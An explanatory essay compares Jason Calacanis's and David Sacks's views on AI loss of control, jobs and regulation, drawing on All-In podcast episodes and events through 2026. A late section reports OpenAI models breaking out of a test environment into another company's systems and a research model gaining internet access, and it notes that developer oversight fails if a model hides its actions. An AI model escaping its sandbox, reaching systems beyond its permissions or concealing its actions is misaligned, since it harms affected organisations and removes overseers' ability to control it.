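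## Whether he takes loss of control more seriously than David Sacks

Calacanis probably does not take loss of control more seriously than Sacks does. He expects AI to destroy more jobs than Sacks does, and sooner, but Sacks has spoken more directly about AI escaping human control. Sacks thinks it is too early to regulate AI to prevent that, and Calacanis is not known to have challenged him on it.

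### Sacks's argument

Sacks had been Trump's AI adviser for about four months when All-In discussed "AI doomerism" on 31 May 2025. He said mass job loss and a superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them to a level "there's simply no evidence for". He thought their aim was global governance of AI. Later he said there was some "nonzero risk" of AI "growing into a superintelligence that's beyond our control". He found it very hard to put a percentage on the risk, but said, "I think about that all the time".

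He argued that if America hobbles its own companies to rule out every chance of extinction, it will probably lose the AI race to China, which won't follow the same rules. This argument against acting on the risk does not depend on anyone's motives. He put the chance of China winning at perhaps 30%, and existential risk at "probably a much lower percentage". He most feared that governments would use AI to control their citizens, and said this was the only one of these dangers he had seen tangible evidence of. His example was "woke AI", such as the Google image generator that drew a black George Washington. He added that President Biden's AI order and chip export rule, hundreds of pages between them, would not have prevented an existential disaster, but said he would be "all ears" when someone "actually figures out how to solve that problem".

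The last point is his best, because a rule about which countries may buy chips is not a method for controlling a superintelligence, and a government could do a lot of economic damage without making people safer. But Sacks wanted a solution before the government acted, and finding one takes research and testing. The Biden administration had set up the AI Safety Institute to do some of that work, and Sacks listed it among the policies he objected to.

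Sacks's percentages compare how likely the two outcomes are, but not how bad they would be. Calacanis exposed this gap, perhaps unintentionally, when he asked for the worst case if China won. Sacks compared it to Huawei's lead in 5G phone networks and defined an American win as 80 to 90% of the world market. Calacanis summed up a Chinese win as China selling "more products and services around the globe" than the United States. Sacks also had military power in mind, since he expects armies of drones and robots. Even so, a 30% chance of Chinese dominance is not obviously worse than, say, a 5% chance of extinction, and Sacks did not argue that it was.

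Sacks also told Friedberg that AI might be on an exponential curve. Even a six-month lead could then be a major advantage, he said, so neither country could agree to slow down. People who fear recursive self-improvement start from much the same premise. If AI improves that quickly, developers also have less time to check each system before the next one arrives.

### Two views of the danger

In 2023 Calacanis was more alarmed than Sacks. He thought AI tools could already do massive harm. In the All-In episode about AutoGPT, Sacks said his co-hosts were "making the AI more powerful than it is", though he believed it would become that powerful. He agreed that it was moving very fast, saying "We are on a bullet train to something", and found it "disconcerting" not to know what. But Calacanis was talking about criminals using AI, and Sacks was mostly talking about misuse too. He imagined someone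 ordering a future agent to plan an act of mass destruction.

By May 2025 Sacks was the one talking about loss of control in the first person. Calacanis brought up superintelligence only to explain what the campaigners believed, adding "as science fiction as it is". He may have meant that the idea sounds like fiction or that it is fiction, but neither suggests much alarm. When Sacks said Biden's rules would not have solved existential risk, Calacanis seems to have added that they didn't deal with "the kill switch" either, though the transcript is garbled. This is the closest he came in that conversation to asking whether people could stop a dangerous AI, and he was agreeing with Sacks.

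Sacks became more dismissive that summer. In August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because no model had improved itself into a godlike superintelligence and the leading ones were clustering at similar levels. This was a fair point against forecasts that one laboratory would suddenly leave the rest behind, but a weaker one against loss of control, because several companies could each build a system they could not stop. It is also hard to reconcile with his claim in May that a six-month lead could be a major advantage.

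### The unanswered question about drivers

The two men disagree much more clearly about jobs. Early in the May 2025 conversation, Calacanis asked Friedberg to agree that within five to ten years machines would do most of the work of truck, taxi and delivery drivers. Friedberg framed it differently, saying that if AI lets one engineer write 20 or 50 times as much software, the money spent on that engineer earns a far higher return, so companies will invest more and create more jobs.

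Calacanis pointed out that Friedberg had not answered and put the question to Palihapitiya. Palihapitiya said, "I'm going to ignore your question," and turned to Anthropic's fundraising. "There's two people not wanting to answer the question about job displacement," Calacanis complained. He later asked Friedberg again, saying there might be more code to write but "There's not gonna be more driving to be done." Friedberg eventually accepted that some current jobs would stop making sense, but he expected new jobs, cheaper goods and a work week under 30 hours.

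Sacks came closer to agreeing about drivers. He thought driving and perhaps basic customer support were uniform enough for AI to take over completely, but that few other jobs were. A salesperson, for instance, also negotiates contracts, helps customers after the sale and passes on their feedback. He also borrowed an argument from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that AI could put 10 to 20 per cent of knowledge workers out of work only if it also made the economy grow at an unheard-of rate. That may be true, but growth would not by itself get money to the people who had lost their jobs.

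Calacanis then brought up Microsoft's decision to cut 6,000 jobs while making record profits, and said AI was making managers less necessary. Sacks called this "total confirmation bias", noting that Calacanis had just been talking about entry-level workers. Sacks had the stronger argument. Calacanis's evidence was that companies were feeding staff messages into a language model to find out who was productive, which helps a manager but does not show that AI had replaced anyone at Microsoft. Calacanis said the coming months would show who was right, but the two were still having the same argument a year later.

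Calacanis was not consistently gloomy even about jobs. In the same conversation he said people were using the moment to frighten workers. He also said the startups he saw now regularly brought in $1 million of revenue per employee, where the target used to be a quarter or half a million. That increase pleases him as an investor, though it also worries him when he thinks about workers.

Calacanis's concern about jobs is only weak evidence that he is concerned about loss of control. Both fears depend on AI becoming very capable, so someone who expects mass unemployment has accepted one premise of the argument about control. Sacks, who said in May 2025 that AI was "still at the chatbot stage", had less reason to worry about either in the near term. But employers replace clerks with AI because it reliably does what it is told, so Calacanis's forecast depends on companies keeping control of their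 systems, at least while they are replacing people. Someone can believe that forecast and still think that an AI with its own aims is science fiction.

### Whether the people who warn mean it

Both men seem to think most of the campaigners are sincere. Sacks said so of Anthropic's people in May 2025, and Calacanis implied it when he called effective altruists delusional. Both also think someone is profiting from the fear.

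Sacks has pressed the second charge harder. In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay saying he was afraid of what AI was becoming and describing it as a mysterious creature, not a predictable machine. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His reply addressed what Anthropic stood to gain, but not Clark's concern about whether people understand the systems they build. A company can be sincerely afraid and still prefer rules that hurt its smaller rivals, so the charge could be true without refuting his concern.

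### What governments and laboratories should do

In 2023 the two men wanted much the same remedy, but Calacanis wanted it sooner. Sacks said that OpenAI already had a safety team and that police would soon have their own AI tools to catch criminals. He argued that a new agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration would have no equivalent of a drug trial for testing whether software was safe, and that approvals would go to companies with political connections. Calacanis wanted the industry to regulate itself immediately so that the government wouldn't have to. The two then argued over who had suggested self-regulation first.

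Sacks has since acted on his view, helping to build an agenda that treated China as the overriding threat and gave catastrophic risk much less weight, according to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026). In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model worried the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Sacks had left his post by then, but he and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in AI, and Trump weakened the plan.

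Sacks continued the argument on 31 July, when he called a letter about slowing AI down performative, according to a summary of that day's All-In episode. The letter was probably the one from laboratory employees that month. In the 21 August episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he argued that proposed AI rules would protect established firms and might hand China the lead. Calacanis had said in June that Anthropic didn't need to call for "a global thing". Both men would therefore leave the decision to slow down with the companies.

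Calacanis and Sacks differ more over what the government should do for workers. In May 2025 Sacks said that it would obviously have to react if AI disrupted jobs on a large scale, but that acting beforehand was "a total power grab". Calacanis agreed, saying "We don't need to be precogs", a reference to the people in *Minority Report* who foresee crimes. By June 2026 he was proposing to rebuild the tax and welfare system before any such disruption had shown up in the unemployment figures. There is no sign of a similar change in his views on loss of control.

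### Coxon's resignation and the September panic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) showed the post at 169 million views a week later.

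Coxon made two claims, and the evidence for the first is stronger. He said that people building AI really believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making AI do what people intend, publicly agreed that they believe it could kill everyone, and put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. Coxon also said that the companies were behaving recklessly. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, objected that he had offered no documents or specific incidents to support this second claim. The political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job".

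By 15 September a Google DeepMind employee had published a similar warning in a farewell post. Siegler (2026) wrote in *AI's "No Fate" Future* that his family was constantly messaging him about the subject.

Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that "this is becoming a panic". His earlier estimate of the risk was closer to the warnings than his tone suggests. In May 2025 he put existential risk at much less than 30%, which could mean a figure just above 10%. He and the head of alignment may disagree less about the odds than about how people should respond to them.

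According to Basu, All-In's hosts spent much of their next episode, on 11 September, portraying the backlash as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. Basu does not say which hosts made the argument. Calacanis moderates the show, so he may have led the attack, argued the other side or mostly asked questions.

Three days later, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was being interviewed on stage at the hosts' annual All-In Summit in Los Angeles when President Trump phoned, and Huang put him on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he called the whole thing "a hoax". Huang's own remarks were milder. He credited Coxon with "great courage" and said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, but he rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage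 call* (Scribner, 2026) quotes neither Calacanis nor Sacks. Huang would be a sensible guest for any technology conference, so booking him doesn't show that the hosts shared his opinion, let alone Trump's.

Calacanis therefore has no known statement of his own about loss of control from the summit or from the episodes between September and December 2026. The subject was hardest to avoid in those months, and the lack of a quotation makes the comparison with Sacks less certain.

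### Sacks's claim that there is no evidence

Later events have weakened what Sacks said about evidence in May 2025. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) later described how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

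These incidents are evidence that developers cannot always keep their most advanced systems within the limits they set, though in both cases people could still intervene. Sacks could cite the pause as support for his view that safety is up to developers, since OpenAI stopped voluntarily and tightened its procedures. But that approach depends on the developer noticing a problem in time and being willing to lose eleven days to its competitors. It would also fail if a model hid its actions well enough. Sacks made his remark about evidence before either incident, and called the fears a panic after the first but before the pause.

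### A difference of substance or of tone

Some evidence suggests that Calacanis is more worried than Sacks about losing control of AI. In 2023 he did not accept Sacks's assurance that dangerous capabilities were still some way off. He approved of Anthropic's restraint with Mythos, and he has written that AGI is already here, which ought to make control more urgent. He is also less tied to the administration. Basu calls him the show's "political outlier", who often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation.

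But his fears in 2023 were about criminals, Mythos was a hacking risk, and his AGI post was about hiring. His independence from Trump may even count against this reading, because he was willing to attack the president over a war and could easily have contradicted him about robots too. Basu says Calacanis otherwise agrees with his co-hosts on "the revolutionary nature of AI", which doesn't show how dangerous he thinks it is.

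The two men probably differ over jobs and in tone rather than over loss of control. Calacanis sounds more worried partly because he introduces the alarming stories and asks the alarming questions, while Sacks usually argues that people are overreacting. Their roles also make the comparison less reliable. Nobody in the May 2025 conversation asked Calacanis what he thought the chance of losing control was, so his failure to give an estimate is weak evidence of what he believes. Sacks was a government official at the time and had good reason to acknowledge the risk, since a flat denial would have sounded reckless. He could also acknowledge it without changing his position on regulation, and he went on opposing the rules that people proposed in response to it.
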